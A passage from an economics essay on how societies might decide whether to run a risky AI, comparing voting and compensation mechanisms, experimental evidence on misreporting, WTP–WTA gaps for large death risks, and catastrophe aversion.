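The mechanism also assumes that a dollar matters equally to a person no matter how much they have already paid or received. This assumption is reasonable if the stakes are small compared with their income. It fails badly if the three use the mechanism to decide how long to run the AI, rather than whether to run it for one more year.

In that version, each person reports how much they would gain or lose from each further year. At a risk of 1% a year, the efficient period is 15 years. Without Flora it would be 50 years, because the weighted mean of v for Dina and Emil starts at 5 and takes that long to reach 10. Flora's charge is the total net gain that Dina and Emil give up between the 15th and the 50th year. They start with a joint income of $60,000, so in thousands of dollars a year it is

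60 · ∫ exp(0.1T) · (0.05 − 0.001T) dT ≈ 770, with T running from 15 to 50

After 15 years, Flora's income is $627,000 a year, so she cannot pay a $770,000 charge out of it. If she had to pay even half of that, she would be much poorer, which would lower her v and make her earlier report untrue.

Tideman and Tullock show that the trouble can appear with three options and much smaller sums. Suppose a voter would pay $32 to have option A instead of B, and $22 to have B instead of C. The same voter would pay $50, not $54, to have A instead of C, because someone who has already paid $22 has less left to spend. A second voter would pay $31 for B over A, $21 for C over B and $51 for C over A. In total, A beats B by $1, B beats C by $1, and C beats A by $1, so there is no winner. Tideman and Tullock would have voters place all the options on a single scale of money, which removes the cycle but forces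 people to report approximations.

If there are only two options, each person can report the most they would pay to get the one they prefer, and the proof that truthful reporting is their best strategy still holds. But people can't pay more than they have, so poor people will report small amounts however much they care.

### Methods that balance the budget

Groves and John Ledyard proposed a different process in 1977. Each person asks for an amount to add to the public good or subtract from it, and the sum of the requests sets its level. Everyone pays a share of the cost, plus a penalty that grows the further their request is from the average of the others'. They also get a refund that depends on how much the others' requests differ from one another. Chen and Plott (1996), who tested the process in a laboratory, explain that the budget always balances and that the outcome is efficient once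 nobody wants to change their request.

The drawback is that each person's best request now depends on everyone else's, so honesty is no longer always best and people have to find the equilibrium, perhaps over many rounds. *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) gives an example in which this becomes a serious difficulty in an economy with many people, which is the case that matters for catastrophe risk.

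Quadratic voting is simpler. People buy votes for or against a proposal, and x votes cost x² dollars. Suppose a person would gain b from the proposal and thinks each vote raises its chance of passing by k. They will buy the number of votes that maximises kbx − x², which is x = kb/2. If k is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to stakes, and the side with more at stake wins. At a risk of 1.25%, Dina, Emil and Flora would vote in the proportions +1.25, +1 and −3.5, so the AI would stop.

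In the version that *One Man, One Bid* tests, each voter also gets back the average of what the others paid. All the money returns to the voters, and nobody can increase their refund by buying more votes. Flora would pay about 83% of the total and get little back, while Dina and Emil would receive more than they paid, so the winning side partly compensates the losing side. The process becomes fully efficient only as the group grows large, because people in a small group will have different estimates of k. In the experiment, participants tried both this and ordinary voting, then chose one for the second half of the session. Among groups of eleven, 90% chose to buy votes.

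Like the pivotal mechanism, quadratic voting measures stakes in dollars, so rich people have more influence for the same strength of feeling. Groups can also cheat by coordinating, since ten people who buy one vote each pay $10 in total, while one person who buys ten votes pays $100.

### When everyone may refuse

Flora cannot opt out of the pivotal mechanism, even if it makes her pay to stop the AI or bear a risk she would refuse. Many people would say that nobody should face a greater risk of death without agreeing to it, but the results for mechanisms that require this agreement are discouraging.

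Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a firm that must compensate every resident before it may pollute. As the number of residents grows, their exaggerated claims prevent production, because the firm cannot pay them all and still make a profit. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a more general result about groups that must approve a proposal unanimously, when each member alone knows what the proposal is worth to them. If these values are independent, then under mild conditions the probability that the group approves an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that approval is efficient.

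Suppose an AI would bring $800 for each person in the country. Half the people would need $1,000 to accept the risk and the other half would need nothing, but nobody else can tell who is in which half. People need $500 on average, so the AI is worth running. In a group of two, a person who needs nothing would be taking a chance by claiming $1,000, because if the other person claimed it too, the AI's $1,600 could not cover the $2,000 claimed and neither would get anything. In a country of millions, one person's claim makes no difference to the decision, so everyone claims $1,000. The developer has only $800 per person to meet these claims, so the AI never runs.

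Dina, Emil and Flora are close to this situation at a risk of 1.1%. Together they need $18,700 to accept the risk, and the AI would produce $20,000. If the developer knows their incomes but not their attitudes to risk, Dina and Emil can both claim to have Flora's v of 10. The claims then add up to $22,000, and the deal fails. The developer would need enough output to pay everyone as if they were the most cautious person in society.

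This is a reason to doubt the idea, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that people will settle such conflicts efficiently by themselves if they can bargain easily. Even if a right to refuse made society safer, it would block AI that benefits everyone along with AI that doesn't. People who think the risk is far above the efficient level will mind this drawback much less than people who think it is far below.

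Two later papers get around this problem. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) drops the assumption that people's valuations are independent. For example, when scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, many people became more worried about them at the same time. When valuations are correlated, a mediator who has heard from everyone else can make a good guess at what the last person really thinks, which weakens that person's bargaining position. With many people, the efficient outcome becomes possible again. Fears about AI must be correlated too, since people read the same news and listen to the same experts.

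Pesendorfer's scheme would be hard to use, however. In its simplest version, people who report that they would suffer receive money only if everyone else reports the same. In a large country this would almost never happen, so the payment would have to be enormous to be worth $1,000 on average. Hardly anyone would regard a tiny chance of a huge payment as compensation for a risk to their life.

Neeman's solution is to divide the rights between the firm and the residents. The law lets the firm pollute up to a limit without paying, and the residents can refuse anything above it. A resident who exaggerates their dislike of pollution may get more money if the firm wants to go above the limit, but may have to pay more if the town wants to go below it. If the limit is well chosen, the two effects roughly cancel. A range of limits will usually work, so legislators don't need to find an exact one.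 In some cases no limit is good enough, and an arbitrator has to force a few people to accept slightly less than their rights would give them.

For AI, this would mean a legal limit on catastrophe risk near the efficient level, with payments only for raising or lowering it. This is more promising than giving all the rights to either developers or the public. But the mediator would need to know roughly how valuations vary across the population. Neeman's model, like the pivotal mechanism, also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

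### How much people lie in experiments

Experiments don't strongly support either part of the theory's prediction that people will lie whenever lying benefits them and tell the truth whenever it doesn't.

*Estimating the demand for public goods* (Bohm, 1972) reports an early test. In November 1969, the Swedish broadcasting company invited a random sample of 605 Stockholm residents to its offices and paid 50 kronor, then worth about $10, to each person who came. In small groups, they stated the most they would pay to watch a new half-hour programme by two well-known comedians. Staff told most of them that the programme would be shown if the stated amounts covered its cost of 500 kronor. The groups differed in what each viewer would then have to pay.

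| What people expected to pay | Number of people | Average amount stated (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| The amount they stated | 23 | 7.61 |
| A percentage of it | 29 | 8.84 |
| One of four amounts, chosen by lottery | 29 | 7.29 |
| A flat 5 kronor | 37 | 7.73 |
| Nothing | 39 | 8.78 |
| Nothing (a purely hypothetical question) | 54 | 10.19 |

People in the first group had a reason to understate, and people who paid nothing had a reason to overstate. The two groups' averages differed in the expected direction, but only by about 15%. Bohm found no significant difference between any two of the first four groups and concluded that economists may have exaggerated the danger of false reports.

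The evidence is weaker than it looks. With so few people and such varied answers, the gap between the first and fifth groups would have had to exceed about 3 kronor, or 40% of the first group's average, to be statistically significant. Ledyard's survey of public goods experiments, *Public Goods*, raises further objections. Bohm had no independent measure of what the programme was worth to the participants, who wrongly believed that many other groups were answering at the same time. The instructions for four of the five payment rules also warned people against giving false amounts, in some cases describing honesty as something of a duty. The results may therefore show what people do after an appeal to their conscience, which is still useful to know because a government could make the same appeal.

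People in experiments on voluntary giving are also less selfish than the theory predicts. According to Ledyard, they typically give 40% to 60% of the efficient amount in a single round, though they give less as the game is repeated.

The pivotal mechanism performs worse in experiments than in theory. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained its rules to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own value for a project. Fewer than 10% of the bids were truthful. The mistakes cost far more than the researchers had expected, and they could not explain them. People probably did not see that honesty was best. Greed is a less likely reason, because nobody can gain by lying alone under these rules. In a 2001 experiment, Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori raised the share of truthful bids from 16% to 47% by giving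 participants a table of payoffs in addition to the rules.

Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, went further and did not explain the rules to participants at all. They split 80 students in Tokyo evenly between the two mechanisms and had them play 20 rounds in changing pairs. The students saw only a table of what both would earn for every pair of numbers they might choose. A project cost 20 units and was worth 9 to one student and 13 to the other, so its total value slightly exceeded its cost. Under the pivotal mechanism, students with the lower value chose one of their best numbers 74% of the time, and those with the higher value 82% of the time. The pairs carried out the project in at least 93% of cases.

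They gained little from it. Each student paid half the cost, so the one with the lower value lost 1 unit even when both reported honestly, and could not refuse. The other student also paid a charge of 1 unit, which used up half of the project's total gain of 2. The student with the lower value did equally well by reporting 8 or the true value of 9, and most chose 8. That doubled the partner's charge to 2 units and wiped out the whole gain.

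In the second procedure, both students offered money, and the project went ahead if the offers covered its cost. It went ahead less often, in 79% of cases, but no money was wasted and the pairs earned more. This comparison favors voluntary offers because each student knew exactly what the project was worth to the other, and nobody would know that about 340 million other people. In a 2006 experiment by Paul Healy, with groups of five who did not know each other's preferences, a procedure closely related to the pivotal mechanism was the most efficient of the five tested.

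Whether people expect to pay also matters. Dillon and Tomaselli (2025) auctioned business licences to firms in a low-income country and found that bids were five times as high when no real money was at stake. A licence is a private good, so misreporting about a shared risk could be larger or smaller. In Bohm's experiment, by contrast, people's answers to the hypothetical question averaged 10.19 kronor, almost the same as the 10.33 kronor they then bid on average for seats in what they took to be a real auction.

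Nobody has run an experiment of this kind with a real catastrophe risk, and a survey would have to rely on hypothetical answers. Governments can partly avoid the problem by using average VSL estimates instead of asking people. Economists often derive these from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, where a worker who exaggerates their fear may lose the job to someone else. No individual can gain by misleading a government that uses these averages. But the averages cover small risks that people take one at a time, and they don't show how caution differs between people with the same income.

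## Large risks and the limits of adding up willingness to pay

The Samuelson rule and the VSL both apply to small changes, but releasing an advanced AI may be a large one. If it brings a single 10% chance of killing everyone, society has to accept or reject the whole risk at once. It cannot accept 0.1 percentage points, see how things go and then decide about the next 0.1. Multiplying a VSL by the probability can give a badly wrong value for a risk this large, and there may be no payment that people would accept for bearing it.

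### From a small risk to a 10% risk

Jones's utility function for γ = 2 is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption of $40,000 a year set to 1. Utility today is then 6 and marginal utility is 1, so the MRS is 6 when there is no risk. At that rate, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth 60% of consumption, or $24,000 a year.

This is more than they would pay to avoid the risk and much less than they would need to accept it. Suppose the danger already exists and they can pay to remove it. The most they would give up is the share m that makes a safe life with less money as good as their present one:

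7 − 1/(1 − m) = 0.9 × 6

This gives m = 37.5%, so their WTP is $15,000 a year. Now suppose they are safe and somebody wants to expose them to the risk. The payment a, again as a share of consumption, has to satisfy

0.9 × [7 − 1/(1 + a)] = 6

This gives a = 200%. Their WTA is $80,000 a year, on top of the $40,000 they already have.

For any risk p, the same steps give a WTP of 6p/(1 + 6p) and a WTA of 6p/(1 − 7p). The table shows all three measures as shares of consumption.

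| Risk of death | MRS times risk | WTP to avoid it | WTA to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | no amount |

Under this utility function, WTP cannot exceed six-sevenths of consumption, because a person left with the remaining seventh would be no better off than dead. WTA has no such limit, and no payment is enough when the risk is above 1 in 7. With log utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c, some payment is always enough. The WTP for a 10% risk is then 45% of consumption and the WTA is 95%. For a 50% risk, the WTA is about 400 times today's consumption.

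A government that used the scaled-up figure of $24,000 could spend too much on safety or accept too much risk. It could buy a safety programme that removes the 10% risk at a cost of $20,000 a year per person, even though expected utility would be 5.0 with the programme and 5.4 without it. It could also approve an AI that doubles everyone's consumption but carries a 10% risk, because the gain of $40,000 exceeds $24,000, even though expected utility would fall from 6 to 5.85.

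The marginal rule can still give the right answer if the government recalculates the MRS at every step. As the risk rises and people receive compensation for it, their MRS goes up from 6 at no risk to about 67 at a risk of 10%. Adding up the compensation for each step gives the full 200%. The error comes from applying an MRS measured at today's risk and income to the whole increase in risk.

### Why WTP and WTA differ

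Economists used to expect WTP and WTA to be nearly equal. In a handbook chapter on contingent valuation, the use of surveys to put money values on public goods, Carson and Hanemann trace this belief to a 1976 paper by Robert Willig. Willig showed that the gap is usually small when a price changes and people can adjust what they buy. Many economists then forgot that the result was about prices. In 1991 Michael Hanemann showed that the gap can be arbitrarily large when someone else changes the amount of a good and people can't choose a different amount.

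Willingness to accept (WTA) can exceed willingness to pay (WTP) partly because people cannot pay more than they have but can accept any amount. The rest of the gap depends on how well money can replace the good. If a town closes a park and there is a similar one nearby, a modest payment will make up for the loss. If nothing that money buys can replace the good, WTA can be infinite even when WTP is small. Money makes up fairly well for a small loss of safety, because a person who takes a 0.1% risk of death will almost certainly live to spend it, but it makes up poorly for a large loss.

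Experiments support this explanation. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the two measures converged for goods with close substitutes, such as candy bars and coffee mugs, but not for a reduction in health risk, even after participants had traded repeatedly.

But substitution does not explain the whole gap between WTA and WTP. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, report that in surveys people often ask about five times as much to give up a reduction in risk as they would pay to get it. In the example above, WTA reaches five times WTP only when the risk is almost 10%, and at a risk of 0.1% it is just over 1% higher than WTP. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which would produce a gap at any size of risk.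 Carson and Hanemann warn that analysts often use WTP where they should use WTA, and so undervalue what people lose. A survey of what people would pay to avoid AI risk could make this mistake if people have a right to be free of that risk.

### What large risks do to the sum and to consent

With this utility function, the highest risk a person would accept, however much money they were offered, is 1/(7c). That is 14.3% for a person with average consumption, 1.4% for one who consumes $400,000 a year and 0.14% for one who consumes $4 million. Nobody who consumes more than about $57,000 a year would accept a 10% risk for any amount of money.

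A single person like this makes the sum of everyone's WTA infinite, however much the AI would produce or others would gain. Unanimous consent is then impossible even if everyone reports honestly, whereas the deals in the earlier bargaining problems failed because people exaggerated. If unanimity were required, the richest and most cautious people would set the limit for everyone. The sum of WTP stays finite because each person can offer only part of their income. The answer therefore depends far more on who holds the right when risks are large than when they are small.

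The result may also depend on which version of the compensation test the government uses. Suppose an AI with a 10% risk would bring its owners $50,000 a year for every member of the public, after allowing for the danger to the owners. Each member of the public has average consumption and gains nothing from the AI. The owners cannot afford the $80,000 that each would need as compensation for the risk, so the AI fails the usual test. Under a reverse version, a change is an improvement if the losers could not pay the winners to give it up. Each member of the public can offer only $15,000, so the AI passes.

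Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, notes that such conflicts become more likely as WTA and WTP move apart. When some people gain and others lose, Hammitt would rather have governments ask directly whether the gains justify the harm than argue about measures of value. When the same people gain and bear the risk, the choice of measure should not matter, because they either prefer the change or they don't. The AI that doubles everyone's consumption at a 10% risk is a case of this kind, and comparing expected utilities is enough to show that everyone is worse off with it.

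### When nobody is left to inherit

The dead-anyway effect, which makes money worth less to people in greater danger, also raises what they would pay for safety. In Russian roulette, a player with the utility function above would give up half of their consumption to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun. They would give up two-thirds to remove one bullet of four, although each removal lowers the risk by the same one-sixth. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) use this game to illustrate the effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, and note that most people's intuition is to pay more to remove the only bullet, because doing so brings complete safety.

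Pratt and Zeckhauser also describe a "high-payment effect", which works against the dead-anyway effect. A person who faces a large risk alone has to pay for the whole reduction, and each further dollar hurts more as they get poorer. A community might pay $1 million to remove a tenth of an expected death, but a typical person who faced that entire risk alone would be unlikely to pay that much. Wealth has the opposite effect on compensation, because each further dollar is worth less to a person as they get richer. In the example above, 100 people who each accept a 0.1% risk need a total of 60% of one person's consumption, while one person who accepts a 10% risk needs 200%. Spreading a danger among more people therefore makes it cheaper to compensate, but a catastrophe risk cannot be spread this way because each person still faces all of it.

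Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should correct for the dead-anyway effect. A dying patient may sensibly spend everything on a slim chance of a cure, but the money would still be useful to others after the patient dies. Porat and Tabbach (2010), in *Risk of Death*, give the example of a man without family who has $4 million and a 40% chance of surviving an illness. An operation would raise this to 50%. He values life itself at $1 million, values spending his wealth at its full amount, and does not care what happens to it after he dies. He would pay up to $1 million for the operation. Porat and Tabbach calculate that it is worth only $100,000 to society, which is the 10-percentage-point increase in his chance of survival multiplied by the $1 million he puts on life itself. His wealth is left out because others will enjoy it if he dies.

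The correction does not apply if everyone dies together. Suppose everyone were in this man's position, and a safety measure would raise humanity's chance of survival from 40% to 50%. If they went without the measure and died, nobody would be left to inherit the money they saved. The measure would therefore be worth up to $1 million per person to society, the same as its value to each individual and ten times the social value Porat and Tabbach calculate for a single death. The effect is much smaller at lower levels of danger. An existing catastrophe risk of 10% raises everyone's MRS by about 11%.

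The lack of surviving heirs also suggests that the ordinary VSL is too low for catastrophe risk. The numerator of Hammitt and Treich's formula for the VSL is u − v, where u is the utility of surviving and v is the utility of leaving one's wealth to others. A worker who dies on the job can still leave a house to the children, but in a catastrophe that kills the children too, v is zero. If leaving an inheritance is worth a tenth as much as surviving, the VSL understates the loss from a common death by about 10%. For parents, this would be in addition to the value they place on their children's own lives.

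### Several catastrophes at once

Suppose the people in the example face a 10% risk that AI kills everyone and an independent 10% risk that an engineered virus does. They would give up 37.5% of their consumption to remove either risk. With both risks, their expected utility is 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, and they would pay at most 53% to remove both, less than the 75% we get by adding the two amounts. Paying 37.5% to remove the first risk leaves them poorer, so they would pay only another 16% of their original consumption to remove the second.

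Now suppose removing each risk costs 30% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. The table shows what happens if people carry out one or both.

| Risks removed | Consumption | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 81% | 4.86 |
| One | 0.7 | 90% | 5.01 |
| Both | 0.4 | 100% | 4.50 |

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even when averting each one alone would be worth its cost. The projects have to be judged together because each is large enough to change what the others are worth. For example, removing either of two risks may be worthwhile, while removing both would leave people worse off than doing nothing. In that case, they should remove one risk and live with the other.

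The same problem arises for less dramatic public goods. Carson and Hanemann give a stylised example in which people in Chicago would pay $100 for cleaner air in their city and then $30 more for cleaner air in the Grand Canyon. A second group, asked in the opposite order, would pay $60 for the Grand Canyon and then $70 for Chicago. Either way the total is $130, but adding each group's first answer gives $160. With enough projects, amounts added this way can exceed people's incomes.

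Adding up compensation, by contrast, understates what people would need. A person who would accept a 10% risk of death from AI for 200% of their consumption would also accept a 10% risk from the virus for the same amount. But the two together bring a 19% chance of death, above the limit of 1 in 7, so no payment would be enough for both. A government that approved dangerous technologies one at a time, and paid the right compensation for each as if it were the only one, could create a total risk that nobody would have accepted. This is a reason to calculate the compensation for AI risk after counting the other dangers that people have already agreed to bear.

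### If we knew who would die

In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) objects to ever valuing deaths by adding up payments for risk. Broome's first premise is that a project is good if it passes the compensation test and the winners actually compensate the losers, because then nobody ends up worse off. The second premise is that, leaving bequests aside, money cannot compensate anyone for immediate and certain death, since the dead cannot spend it. It follows that a project sure to kill a known person has an infinite cost.

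Economists avoid this result by asking people for their valuations before anyone knows who will die, when each person will accept a modest sum to bear a small risk. Broome's last premise is that this ignorance should make no difference. A particular person will die either way, and accepts the modest sum only because they don't know it will be them. So the modest sum is not the true cost of the project, and a government that relies on it takes advantage of people's ignorance.

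Several of Broome's examples support the last premise. In one, a computer has put the names of a project's future victims in a sealed box. If the government opens the box, it must reject the project as infinitely costly, but if it leaves the box shut, it can go ahead. In another, one project will kill a known person, and a second will kill a thousand people nobody can yet identify. Adding up compensation favours the second. And if people ignore risks as small as 1 in 10 million, a country of 50 million could kill five people at random and count the cost as zero.

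Broome argues that passing the compensation test can show that a project is good, but failing it does not show that a project is bad. He therefore does not conclude that every project that kills someone is wrong. Broome compares money to roses. No number of roses would make up for a serious loss, but this only means that roses are a poor measure of such losses. Money is a better measure, though still not good enough for matters of life and death.

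Broome's claim that the cost is certain to be infinite fails for an AI with a 1% risk of killing everybody and no risk of killing only some. The slip of paper in the sealed box would read either "everyone" or "nobody", so the government does not know that anyone will die. There is a 99% chance that everybody will receive the payment and live to spend it. The choice is more like one person's decision to have a risky operation than like approving a construction project that is sure to kill some of its workers.

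Part of the objection remains. Broome thinks it is also wrong to rely on ignorance that further research could remove. If a developer's private tests suggest that its AI is dangerous, or if another year of study would probably settle the matter, people who accept a small payment today are in much the same position as those who do not know what is in the box. If the catastrophe happens, everybody will lose and nobody will have been compensated. A defender of the payments therefore has to argue that people may reasonably accept a gamble, not that the payments leave everyone unharmed. The objection also applies fully to smaller AI accidents that are almost certain to kill some people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

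Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, agree that information about who is in danger should not change the decision in a case like Broome's. They attribute the change to adding up amounts of money. In a version of their example, two people have $100,000 each and care only about their expected wealth, which counts as zero if they die. A project gives each of them $12,000 and exposes them to an average risk of death of 10%. If neither knows who is in more danger, each needs $11,111 in compensation, so the project passes. If they learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other faces none, the first needs $25,000 and the second needs nothing. The average rises to $12,500 and the project fails, although their average expected utility is the same in both cases.

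Because of the dead-anyway effect, the required payment more than doubles when the risk doubles. If the analyst weights each dollar by its expected value to the person who receives it, the weighted payment only doubles. Broome draws a similar conclusion in a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*. The harm of a risk is proportional to its probability, so a measure that rises faster than the probability does not measure harm on a constant scale.

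Extinction avoids the distortion in Hammitt and Treich's example, because learning more about the danger changes everyone's risk by the same amount. But a given sum of money still doesn't always represent the same amount of utility. For a person with average consumption, a 10% risk reduces expected utility by exactly ten times as much as a 1% risk, but the compensation they would require to accept it (WTA) is 31 times as large. For large risks, comparing expected utilities is therefore more reliable than comparing sums of money. But when people differ, a planner who does this has to decide how much weight to give each person's utility, a judgement that Hicks hoped the compensation test would make unnecessary.

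### All of humanity or a tenth of it

The Samuelson sum, like Jones's models, counts a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a random 10% of people, because each person needs the same compensation either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones grants that this could justify lower limits on AI risk. In their 2021 chapter, Hammitt and Treich show that standard cost-benefit analysis, utilitarianism and two theories that give extra weight to the worse off all treat the two cases as equally bad.

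Catastrophe aversion is a preference for a higher chance of few deaths over a lower chance of many, when the expected number of deaths is the same. A planner can express it by valuing each outcome at, for example, the square root of everyone's total utility. If a tenth of the population dies for certain, the planner's valuation falls to √0.9, or 94.9%, of its original level. A 5.1% chance that everyone dies lowers it by the same amount. For small risks, a chance of extinction counts about twice as much as a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths, so for people with a v of 6 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk from AI falls from 1.67% to 0.83% a year.

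The best argument for this view is that a group of survivors can rebuild and have children. (How much those future people are worth is a separate question, discussed earlier.) Survivors can also inherit the wealth of the dead. If a tenth of the population were certain to die, and all consumption came from wealth that survivors could inherit, each survivor would consume 11% more than before. With the utility function above, expected utility would then be 5.49, compared with 5.40 for a 10% chance of extinction. The advantage is small, and it would be smaller in reality because people's earnings stop when they die.

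Grief, however, favors the common risk. Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that a family may prefer to fly on one plane, even though a crash would kill them all, because nobody would be left to mourn. In the inheritance example, grief that lowered the survivors' utility by 2% would be enough to reverse the ranking. A planner who cares about equality might also prefer the common risk, because everyone lives or dies together. The common risk also has a 90% chance of killing nobody, while the alternative is certain to kill about 800 million people.

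Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with distributing risk fairly. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that when people's deaths are independent, making their risks more equal makes a disaster with many victims more likely. The expected number of deaths is one whether two people each face a risk of one-half or a thousand people each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, but at most two people can die in the first case, while in principle all thousand could die in the second. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich found in 2017, according to Hammitt and Treich, that the relationship is more complicated when deaths are linked, because moving risk from one person to another can also change how likely they are to die together. With extinction, the risks are already equal and the deaths completely linked, so a planner cannot make the disaster less catastrophic by letting a few people bear more of the danger.

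Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys and experiments on catastrophe aversion in 2017 and found that most did not support it, perhaps because people care more about sharing risks fairly. But people may feel differently about extinction than about plane crashes and floods, which leave most of the world alive.

A catastrophe-averse planner may also overrule everyone. If people with a v of 6 faced an AI risk of 1.2% a year and cared only about their own lives and incomes, they would all want to use the AI. The planner with the square-root rule would forbid it, though it is hard to say for whose sake. The case for a lower limit is stronger if people think extinction is worse than their own deaths, because that concern belongs in their MRS, even though the VSL does not include it.
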